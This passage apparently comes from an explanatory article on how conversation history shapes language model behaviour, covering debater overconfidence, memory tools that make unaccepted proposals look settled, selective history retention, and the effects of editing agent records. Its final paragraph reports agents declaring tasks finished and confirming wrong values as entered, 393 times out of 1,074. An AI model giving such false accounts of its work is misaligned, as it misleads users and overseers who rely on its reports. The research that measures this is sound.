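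It is less clear that rereading their own speeches caused the models' rise in confidence. The models were also instructed to argue for one side, and they always gave their confidence before the opponent had answered their latest argument. Prasad and Nguyen did not test debaters with their own earlier speeches hidden. When they asked models to consider how the opponent might win, the rise shrank to about 3 points, even though the models could still see their speeches.

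Confidence can also fall during a long task. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, Claude's average estimate of success fell as its attempts went on.

### What a shorter or cleaner history can lose

Deleting old replies removes useful material along with the errors. A user who writes "the second one is not working" may mean the second reference in an earlier reply, and the model can't help without seeing it. An agent that loses its record of unfinished work may repeat steps or skip them. Old replies also help a model stay consistent, for example by using the same names throughout a program.

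Records of agreed decisions are especially useful, but memory tools can distort them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that storing a proposal can make it look settled even though the user never accepted it. One personal agent, Hermes, also kept the old value in 27% to 47% of cases where a value had been revised.

A more selective approach is to keep old replies only when they are likely to help. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide this for each message. By their measure, this method kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens.

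Correcting an agent's history can do more harm than leaving it alone if the mistake still exists outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a task, such as filling in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with the wrong value still in place.

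The new model got 50% of the next few entries right with the history unedited, and 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had already entered the correct value. The rewritten history gave the model no reason to go back and fix that entry, but this can't explain the whole drop, because most of it was on other entries.

Keeping the error and adding a note that identified it and gave the correct value worked much better. The model then got 66% of the entries right, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. All of these histories came from other models, so the results concern the accuracy of a record rather than a model's preference for its own work.

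False records of success also arose without any editing. Agents declared 1,074 of the original tasks finished, and in 393 of them the plan contained a wrong value that the agent had confirmed in its record as entered. To correct such a record, a developer needs to know the right value. In a separate test, Pakhomov and colleagues found no clear benefit from a note that identified the error but did not give the correct value.
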